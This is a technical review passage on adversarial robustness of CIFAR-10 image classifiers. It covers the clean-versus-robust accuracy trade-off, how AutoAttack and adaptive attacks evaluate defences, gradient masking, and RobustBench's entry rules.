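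Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, provide a more controlled comparison. They trained ResNet-18s with both losses, used separate validation images to decide when to stop training, measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, and averaged the results over five runs. The Madry loss gave 82.46% clean and 48.39% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 81.47% and 49.14%. TRADES gained 0.75 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.99 points of clean accuracy. This suggests that most of the nine-point lead on the leaderboard comes from other details of training.

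### Comparing whole curves

A fair comparison of two methods requires training each one at several settings of the weight that balances clean accuracy against robustness. If a method has no such weight, researchers can vary the perturbation budget used in training instead. Both methods should use the same network, training images, training length and stopping rule, and should be tested with the same attack and perturbation budget. Each method then gives a curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy, and it is most useful to compare their robust accuracies at the same clean accuracy.

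For example, suppose a new method gives a ResNet-18 with 84.5% clean accuracy. In the sweep above, this falls between the TRADES results at weights 2 and 3, and linear interpolation between them gives about 49.0% robust accuracy. To improve on TRADES, the new method has to beat 49.0% under the same attack. Beating the 44.68% that TRADES reaches at a weight of 1 would not show an improvement, because that network has higher clean accuracy.

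If one method has higher robust accuracy than the other at every clean accuracy, it is better however often attacks occur. If their curves cross, the choice depends on the share of images that are attacked. Repeated runs are also necessary, because methods often differ by less than a percentage point.

The attack must also be strong, since a weak one can overstate the robustness of some methods more than others. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a robust network alongside an ordinary one. The robust network learns to produce the same outputs on attacked images as the ordinary network produces on the originals. Under 20-step PGD, it had 88.22% clean and 57.55% robust accuracy, ahead of TRADES on both with the same architecture and budget. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is 52.86%, which is 0.22 points below TRADES. Many users would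 still prefer it, because it correctly classifies 330 more unmodified test images than TRADES and only 22 fewer under attack.

The trade-off curve for a single method can have a different shape in another setup. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained TRADES on CIFAR-10 with weights of 1, 3 and 6. Clean accuracy was 84.96%, 85.55% and 84.46%, and robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was 43.66%, 46.63% and 48.58%. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 therefore improved both clean and robust accuracy.

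### The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the exchange may be inevitable. They construct a classification problem in which it provably is, even with unlimited training data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One robust feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
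- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR image, and η is 0.054. Each weak feature alone predicts the label correctly about 52% of the time. Averaging all of them removes most of the noise, so the sign of the average is correct more than 99% of the time. For high clean accuracy, a classifier should use the average and ignore the robust feature, which is correct only 95% of the time.

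An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or about 0.11, can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The same budget is far too small to flip the robust feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only the robust feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

The theorem extends this to every classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ here is an error rate, not a perturbation), robust accuracy under this attack is at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

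Some attacked examples look exactly like unmodified examples of the other class. After the attack, most positive examples have a robust feature of +1 and weak features that look negative, just like unmodified negative examples whose robust feature is wrong. Unmodified examples with a wrong robust feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths. It then misclassifies the attacked examples that look the same. The robust feature is still right in 95% of attacked examples, but the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, so at most 19% of attacked examples are classified correctly.

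In the error identity, the accurate classifier has almost no natural error and a boundary error close to 100%, while the robust one has 5% natural error and no boundary error. Unlike in the alternating bands, the attack here isn't large relative to the features that matter, so this problem seems closer to a case where an imperceptible change makes a network misclassify an image.

The theorem applies to CIFAR only if CIFAR images have a similar structure, which the proof doesn't address. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier for their problem is both very accurate and robust, whereas people often assume that humans are both when classifying photographs. They reply that humans do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that humans ignore. If so, a network that can't use those features will lose accuracy even if a perfect classifier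 exists.

### How far apart the CIFAR-10 classes are

Yang and colleagues tested whether CIFAR-10 images of different classes are close enough together to force a trade of clean accuracy for robustness. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label by ℓ∞ distance. The smallest such distance was 0.212, or about 54 brightness steps. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. Attacks are usually limited to 8 steps, so even if an attacker moved two images of different classes towards each other, they would still be at least 38 steps apart.

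A perfect classifier provably exists whenever every two classes are at least twice the attack budget apart. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A cat image is at distance 0 from the set of cat images and at least 54 steps from every other class. After an attack of 8 steps, it is at most 8 steps from the set of cat images and at least 46 from any other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". Its natural error and boundary error are both zero.

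This replies directly to Tsipras and colleagues. In their problem, the two classes overlap because normally distributed features are unbounded, and the attack is at least as large as the distance between the class averages. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the smallest measured distance between classes is almost seven times the perturbation budget.

But nobody could build the classifier in the proof, because it needs the complete set of possible images for each class, which amounts to knowing every label in advance. With only the training images available, the obvious substitute is to copy the label of the nearest one, and Yang and colleagues note that this is a different classifier. Their measurement shows that every test image is far from the training images of other classes, but a test image can be just as far from those of its own class, so the measurement doesn't imply that the substitute would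 work.

The separation may also have little to do with the classes themselves. Two photographs are at least 54 steps apart under ℓ∞ if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, as is true of nearly any two different photographs. Apart from near-duplicates, the result would probably be much the same if the labels were assigned at random. Yang and colleagues concede that they measured only the images in the dataset, and that the full distributions could be closer together. They didn't measure the separation for CIFAR-100.

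*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists. In these problems, a simple algorithm can also learn from data a linear classifier that has 100% clean accuracy and just reads the sign of one coordinate. The paper's "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that these two facts don't guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

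Yang and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that learning is the obstacle. The table shows results for one of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained with the Madry method and attacked with 10-step PGD.

| Images | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99.84% | 93.45% | 0.16% | 6.39% |
| Test | 83.51% | 43.51% | 16.49% | 40.00% |

The network is accurate and fairly robust on its training images, so a lack of capacity can't explain the poor test results. What it learned about those images doesn't carry over to new ones.

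They then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at a weight of 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy by 0.23 points. With the Madry method, it raised clean accuracy by 1.69 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.44 points. The TRADES result shows that the exchange between clean and robust accuracy was not fixed, though clean accuracy stayed about nine points below the 93.81% of their ordinary network.

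### Too little training data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how adversarial training can raise natural error even when a perfect robust classifier exists and every attacked training image has the correct label. It attributes the increase to finite training data. A network with many parameters can fit the same data in many ways, and adding attacked images changes which fit the training method selects.

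They show this with linear regression, where the model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose the first two of three true coefficients are 1 and 0, and the only training point reveals just the third. The method picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data, so it correctly sets the second to 0 but also sets the first to 0, when it should be 1.

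If we now add a correctly labelled point that determines only the sum of the first two coefficients, which is 1, the smallest coefficients that fit are 1/2 and 1/2. The first coefficient is now closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong. If the second input's variance in real data is more than three times the first's, the overall error rises even though the model has more correct data. With enough varied data, the model would recover all three coefficients and the problem would disappear.

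*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie roughly along a straight line. Ordinary training fits the line, which is close to the staircase everywhere. Robust training also has to fit the flat part of the step around each training point, and the resulting curve can be far from the staircase where there are no points.

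If this explains the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it does on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, in which adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images but began to reduce it as the number grew. The improvement was clear on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10. Both trends may be part of the same pattern. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the loss first grows with the amount of data and later shrinks to zero.

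The explanation also suggests a remedy, robust self-training, which other researchers had already proposed. It has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Train a robust network on both sets.

An ordinary network labels new photographs mostly correctly because its clean accuracy is high. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that using such labels in robust training removes the exchange of clean accuracy for robustness in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled photographs and tested robustness with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

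| Training | Extra photographs | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 96.1% |
| Madry | No | 87.3% | 45.8% | 12.7% | 41.5% |
| Madry | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% | 10.3% | 26.6% |

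With the extra photographs, both natural error and boundary error fell for each robust method. For TRADES, 5.7 of the 7.7 points of added robust accuracy came from lower natural error. The gain for the Madry method is less certain, because its figures without the extra photographs match those in the 2017 paper, and later training runs with the same method have done better.

Even with the extra photographs, TRADES still has 4.6 points more robust accuracy than the Madry method but 2.1 points less clean accuracy. The ordinary network also improved, and remains 4.6 points ahead of the best robust network in clean accuracy.

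### A different definition of robust error

Pang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training objective. A photograph can be ambiguous, so the best possible classifier would give it probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% dog. After a slight change to the image, the right probabilities might be 80% and 20%. "Cat" is still the most likely label, but Madry training uses the first set of probabilities as the target for both images. It would therefore penalise a classifier that gave the exact probabilities everywhere.

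SCORE (self-consistent robust error) instead compares the network's prediction on a changed image with the true probabilities for that changed image. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities then has zero error, so accuracy and robustness have the same ideal solution.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so SCORE can't be minimised directly. Pang and colleagues show that, for suitable measures of difference, SCORE stays within a fixed distance of the usual robust error. In practice, they keep the existing training methods but replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between probabilities, with the squared error.

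This does not change robust accuracy. Test accuracy depends only on the most likely label, so if no allowed change to an image alters its correct label, the same predictions are errors under the old and new definitions. The new results are therefore comparable with other leaderboard figures.

On a ResNet-18 without extra data, squared error (with a cap on the loss) raised TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75% clean accuracy and from 49.14% to 49.57% robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues also varied the TRADES weight on a WideResNet-28-10 trained with a million synthetic images, using AutoAttack at 8/255:

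| Weight | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% | 13.36% | 25.86% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% | 12.81% | 26.14% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% | 12.11% | 26.78% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% | 11.40% | 27.71% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% | 10.72% | 29.15% |

Lowering the weight from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy by almost two points without reducing robust accuracy, because natural error fell by slightly more than boundary error rose. Lowering it further, from 3 to 2, raised clean accuracy by 0.68 points but reduced robust accuracy by 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, lowering the weight from 4 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 61.94% to 63.12% and reduced robust accuracy from 31.21% to 31.01%.

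This curve is much flatter than the one from 2019, but the new definition can't explain all of the difference. The network is also larger, the training recipe is newer, and training uses a million extra images. Pang and colleagues themselves say that a trade-off remains in practice because training data are limited.

### What later training has shown

The RobustBench entries below show how both errors have changed since TRADES. Except for the last, all the networks are of roughly similar size.

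| CIFAR-10 model | Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% |
| Robust self-training, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | 10.31% | 30.16% |
| Improved augmentation, 2022 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 88.71% | 57.81% | 11.29% | 30.90% |
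| Decision-boundary training, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 10 million synthetic | 93.69% | 63.89% | 6.31% | 29.80% |
| Better diffusion models, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% | 67.31% | 7.56% | 25.13% |
| Leading model, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.32% | 19.97% |

The 2022 model is the clearest evidence that TRADES did not have to give up clean accuracy for robustness in 2019. It uses the same architecture as TRADES and no extra images, yet its clean accuracy is 3.79 points higher and its robust accuracy is 4.73 points higher. About four fifths of the gain in robust accuracy comes from lower natural error. Its boundary error is less than a point lower, so robust accuracy alone may exaggerate how much better it resists attacks.

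Better training and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy, but the two 2023 models still show a trade-off between them. They share an architecture, and the one with 3.42 points more robust accuracy has 1.25 points less clean accuracy, although it also had twice as many synthetic images. Among single networks with more than 50% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy on the leaderboard is 93.73%, about a point below the undefended WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%. The undefended network was trained without extra images, and its lead would probably be larger with them.

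## Defences that lost their reported robustness under AutoAttack

Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy, and by 2020 so many defences had failed under stronger attacks that a new defence was difficult to judge without an independent test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. They re-tested published models with it and found that several had almost no robustness.

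### Why PGD can miss vulnerable images

PGD follows the gradient of the loss. If the gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, PGD can fail even when a successful perturbation exists. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. A defence can cause it by accident, and its designers may then mistake a failed attack for robustness.

One cause is a badly scaled loss. A network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the image is:

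(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

If p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0 and the gradient almost vanishes. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than all the others, for example, the other probabilities are about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing all the scores by 100 wouldn't change any predicted label, but it would cut the difference to 2 and give PGD a usable gradient.

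Croce and Hein tested the effect of the scale of the scores on a defended ResNet-18 with 81.30% clean accuracy. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much stronger. In the full test, robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% under one using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently avoided the problem in their own evaluation.

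PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at several step sizes on models including the 2017 Madry model and TRADES. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and extremely small steps gave no better results. Running too few steps can overstate robustness, but running many doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

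Some defences also contain discontinuous or random operations, which make the gradient at one point a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

### The four attacks

Two of AutoAttack's four parts use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at fixed points, such as steps 22, 41, 57 and 70 of a 100-step run. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

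- **APGD-CE** runs APGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss and accepts any wrong label.
- **APGD-T** uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries nine target classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them and on CIFAR-100 is the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. It uses gradients of the raw scores and also tries nine target classes.
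- **Square Attack** makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it can work when they are useless. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

The scale-free loss is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its basic form is:

−(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 still gives −3/8. The loss becomes positive only when the network mislabels the image. APGD-T uses a targeted version with a slightly different denominator.

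An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four helps because different attacks can succeed on different images, and each attack does badly on some models. In Croce and Hein's tests, the largest shortfall against the best single attack on the same model was 89 points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and just under 12 for APGD-T.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

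Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components, most of them trained on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation.

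The table shows the robust accuracy of six CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with the 2017 Madry model for comparison. k-Winners-Take-All uses the rounded budget of 0.031, and the others use 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, 2017 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
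| Hidden-space restriction | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Bilateral Adversarial Training alters both the image and its label during training. Its reported robust accuracy is close to its accuracy under APGD-CE, so the original figure seems to come from relying on the cross-entropy loss. Attacks that avoid this loss roughly halve that accuracy. FAB-T is the strongest single attack, and the other three break 184 images that it missed. Under AutoAttack, the measured boundary error rises from 34.2% to 63.45%, while natural error stays at 7.20%.

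Bilateral Adversarial Training's reported clean and robust accuracy were both higher than the Madry model's. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is 14.69 points lower than the Madry model's, though its natural error is still 5.66 points lower. It therefore has the lower expected error only if attackers alter fewer than about 28% of the images.

The hidden-space defence trains the network to keep the internal features of different classes far apart. Of the 10,000 test images, the network mislabels 1,084 without an attack and another 8,888 under attack, leaving 28 classified correctly (0.28%). Even APGD-CE lowers accuracy to 8.16%, about a quarter of the reported figure, so the loss function used in the original attack was probably not the main problem. A better-chosen step size may have been enough to produce most of this drop.

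Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks are trained so that the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels looks like a natural image. Under AutoAttack, the network classifies only 26 of the 10,000 test images correctly (0.26%), compared with a reported robust accuracy of 15.5%. Both versions of APGD break almost all the others, so the network's gradients are clearly usable for attacks. Croce and Hein had to retrain the model from the released code, so part of the drop could come from differences between their network and the original.

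Robust accuracy measured with a single attack can be badly misleading. The network trained with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss has 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD-CE, which would be far higher than any model on today's leaderboard, but 0% under APGD-T.

RobustBench also lists ClusTR, a 2020 defence that trains a network to cluster images by their features. It has 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. An undefended network of the same architecture also has zero robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 3.75 points higher. The defence therefore lowered clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy at this attack budget.

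### High clean accuracy as a warning sign

Most robust models in 2020 had much higher natural error than an undefended network, so a defence that reduced clean accuracy only slightly might have seemed suspicious. Croce and Hein's tests of 28 CIFAR-10 models, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or 0.031, make it possible to check whether that suspicion was justified.

| Clean accuracy | Models | Fell by more than 10 points | Largest fall among the others |
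|---|---|---|---|
| Above 89% | 9 | 8 | 2.97 points |
| Below 89% | 19 | 2 | 5.74 points |

Eight models in the first row fell by more than 15 points. The exception is the 2019 robust self-training model, which used 500,000 extra photographs. High clean accuracy was therefore a strong warning sign in this group, although choosing the 89% threshold after seeing the results makes the sign look more reliable than it would have been in advance.

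Low clean accuracy did not guarantee robustness. k-Winners-Take-All has a natural error of 20.72%, the second highest of the 28, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.90 points lower than reported.

Some later models have both high clean accuracy and real robustness. One is the leading CIFAR-10 model. Another is a smaller network trained on 50 million synthetic images, which has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists 27 defended models with more than 90% clean accuracy, and 21 of them have at least 56% robust accuracy.

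All 21 models rely on extra photographs or synthetic images, either directly or through a network they build on. The old warning still holds for models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Eight of these have more than 89% clean accuracy, but none of them has more than 36.64% robust accuracy. Among those with at least 50% robust accuracy, the highest clean accuracy is 88.71%. A claim of 92% clean and 60% robust accuracy would therefore be unremarkable for a network trained on millions of synthetic images, but would need very careful testing for one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

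### Adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. An adaptive attack goes further by using knowledge of how a particular defence works to get around whatever stops the standard attacks. There are several common approaches:

- If an operation has no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but keeps the real operation when computing the network's output. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
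- If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- If the defended network is hard to attack directly, the attacker transfers perturbations from a related network, called a surrogate.
- If gradients are no help at all, the attacker searches at random, with many restarts.

The perturbations must still fool the unaltered defence, so each success is a failure of the defence itself. Further attacks lowered the AutoAttack figure for the four models in the table. The last column gives the best known robust accuracy of the network each defence was added to.

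| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Network without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse on the leading model | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the network's output jumps and its gradients are unreliable. FAB-T didn't break a single image, and Square Attack was the most effective of the four. Croce and Hein then gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, which lowered robust accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. The current figure of 7.40% comes from 30 restarts of Square Attack together with APGD-CE. Its boundary error is therefore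 at least 71.88%, compared with 60.78% under AutoAttack.

The stable neural ODE adds a block that works like a physical system settling into equilibrium, so that slightly different inputs should end up in similar states. Under AutoAttack, the block seemed to add almost five points of robust accuracy to the original network. But when the evaluation also included perturbations computed on the original network, the defended version's robust accuracy fell 2.36 points below the original's. Its clean accuracy is still 1.50 points higher, so the block may have traded some robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

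MeanSparse modifies a trained network by replacing activations close to their average with the average itself. Small changes in those activations then have no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero. An attack can get around this by using BPDA. Under such an attack, the leading model's apparent gain of 1.57 points in robust accuracy became a loss of 0.61, with 0.08 points from higher natural error and 0.53 from higher boundary error. The other network's apparent gain of 1.01 points became a loss of 2.13.

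### Randomised defences and purification

A randomised defence can give different predictions for the same image, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. Croce and Hein tested six such models, three of them at two perturbation budgets. They averaged each gradient over 20 computations and measured accuracy over five runs. All nine robust accuracies were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. The robust accuracy of one model with 90.99% clean accuracy fell from about 47.6% to 9.92% at 8/255.

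AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, AutoAttack-rand, which uses only two forms of APGD with averaged gradients. FAB is unsuitable for them because it finds perturbations at the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label.

Purification methods use a generative model to try to remove the perturbation from an image before classifying it. They usually take many random denoising steps, so attacks need a lot of compute and good gradients are hard to obtain. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites robust accuracies of 71.29% and 70.47% for two such methods on CIFAR-10. It doesn't list their clean accuracies beside these figures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of each robust error is natural error. Both figures come from AutoAttack-rand, which omits Square Attack, the standard version's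 direct check against gradient masking.

### Weaker tests in 2026

The choice of attack can still change the size of a claimed improvement. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module called A3 that scales down some of a network's internal activations. The table gives their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The middle row is the network trained with A3 but tested with it switched off.

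| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

A3 seems to add 9.54 points of robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 3.00 under AutoAttack. Increasing PGD to 100 steps barely changes the apparent gain. Most of the gain under AutoAttack seems to come from training with the module, since switching it on at test time adds only 0.56 points, compared with 7.10 under 20-step PGD. Switching it on adds 0.71 points under an attack that uses the difference between raw scores as its loss. The module therefore probably makes the cross-entropy loss less useful to an attacker without protecting many more images. Gonçalves and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a smooth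 selection instead of the hard selection in k-Winners-Take-All.

Researchers also shorten AutoAttack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) tests on 25% of the test images, uses 40 attack steps instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. Wang estimates that this raises robust accuracy by about 0.5 points compared with RobustBench. Wang's re-tests of four CIFAR-10 networks without the paper's added defence support this estimate, with scores 0.0 to 0.6 points above their leaderboard values.

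The smaller sample is a larger source of uncertainty. At 74% robust accuracy, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way with 2,500 images, compared with 0.9 for the full test set. The 1.7-point margin is too wide for a close comparison with the leaderboard, though it matters less when comparing models tested on the same images.

The 0.5-point estimate also applies to ordinary networks, and Wang's defence is harder to attack. It classifies an image by its distance from a typical example of each class. Those examples depend partly on the labels the original classifier gives to the current batch, so a small perturbation can change one of these labels and make the output jump. An early version relied entirely on such examples, and Wang found that its apparent robustness was only gradient masking.

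For the final version, he attacked two surrogates (the original classifier and a smoothed copy of the defence) and ran Square Attack on the defence itself. On the leading CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. These attacks test the defence much better than standard AutoAttack alone would. But the extra restarts against k-Winners-Take-All suggest that a shorter attack could miss more images on a discontinuous network than on an ordinary one, so the 2.3-point gain needs a full evaluation.

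### The claim for oscillatory predictive learning

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. That is 2.92 points above the leading model, and they estimate that training took 358 times less computation. Their network's clean accuracy is 86.81%, so its natural error is more than twice the leading model's (13.19% vs. 6.32%), but its boundary error is about half (10.18% vs. 19.97%).

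The method, oscillatory predictive learning, uses artificial neurons that behave like coupled oscillators. Each neuron is a small rotating vector that its neighbours pull towards alignment, which might stop a local disturbance from spreading. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on the labels as usual. Because the oscillators start in random positions, Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack-rand and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. The 76.63% is a mean over five trained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

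They ran several further checks for gradient masking:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack-rand | 76.63% |
| 100-step PGD transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does worse than AutoAttack-rand, as it should if the network's gradients are informative. They call the opposite result a typical sign of gradient masking. But the transfer attack doesn't use this network's gradients either, and it breaks about 600 more images per 10,000 than AutoAttack-rand. Transfer attacks are normally much weaker than direct ones, as they were against the 2017 Madry model.

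Robust accuracy counts the worst result for each image, so this network's figure is at most 70.59%, which is 3.12 points below the leading model's. Combining the attacks would probably lower it further, because they are unlikely to succeed on exactly the same images. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that AutoAttack-rand doesn't give the worst case here and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure, but they still report 76.63% in the abstract.

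Small design changes also have large effects. Increasing each oscillator's dimension from two to four raises clean accuracy to 92.06% but lowers robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends on a narrow range of oscillator behaviour. Another possibility is that only the two-dimensional oscillators hide the gradients. Two further runs with identical listed settings reached 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy, a difference that the reported standard deviation does not reflect.

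A version without random starting positions scored 76.81%, so the network's robustness does not depend on randomness. Running all four standard attacks on that version would allow a direct comparison with the leaderboard. Perturbations transferred from other oscillator networks would be a harder test than those from a ResNet-50, because other oscillator networks probably share more weaknesses with the target.

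## The RobustBench ranking and scores that combine the two accuracies

RobustBench ranks defences by robust accuracy alone, so a network can rank above another that makes about half as many natural errors. The leaderboard accepts only defences that its standard attacks can test reliably. This rule would exclude the oscillator network in the form that Habibi and colleagues tested, because its neurons start in random positions.

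### Which defences may enter

Croce and colleagues set three conditions for a classifier:

- Its gradients must not be zero in general. If a network first rounds every pixel value to a few levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker then has to search without gradients, which works less well, or build an approximation for that one defence, which is hard to standardise.
- It must give the same output every time it sees the same image. Averaging the gradient over many runs helps against random defences but may not be enough. If the label itself varies between runs, robust accuracy also needs a different definition.
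- It must not solve an optimisation problem for each image before labelling it. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

RobustBench's maintainers set these conditions because defences that violate them often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They concede that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can improve robustness and some proofs of robustness depend on it. They chose reliable figures over accepting more kinds of defence, and say they will lift the conditions if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, the conditions also exclude purification methods with random denoising steps.

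The conditions don't keep out every defence that AutoAttack overestimates. k-Winners-Take-All and MeanSparse both got in.

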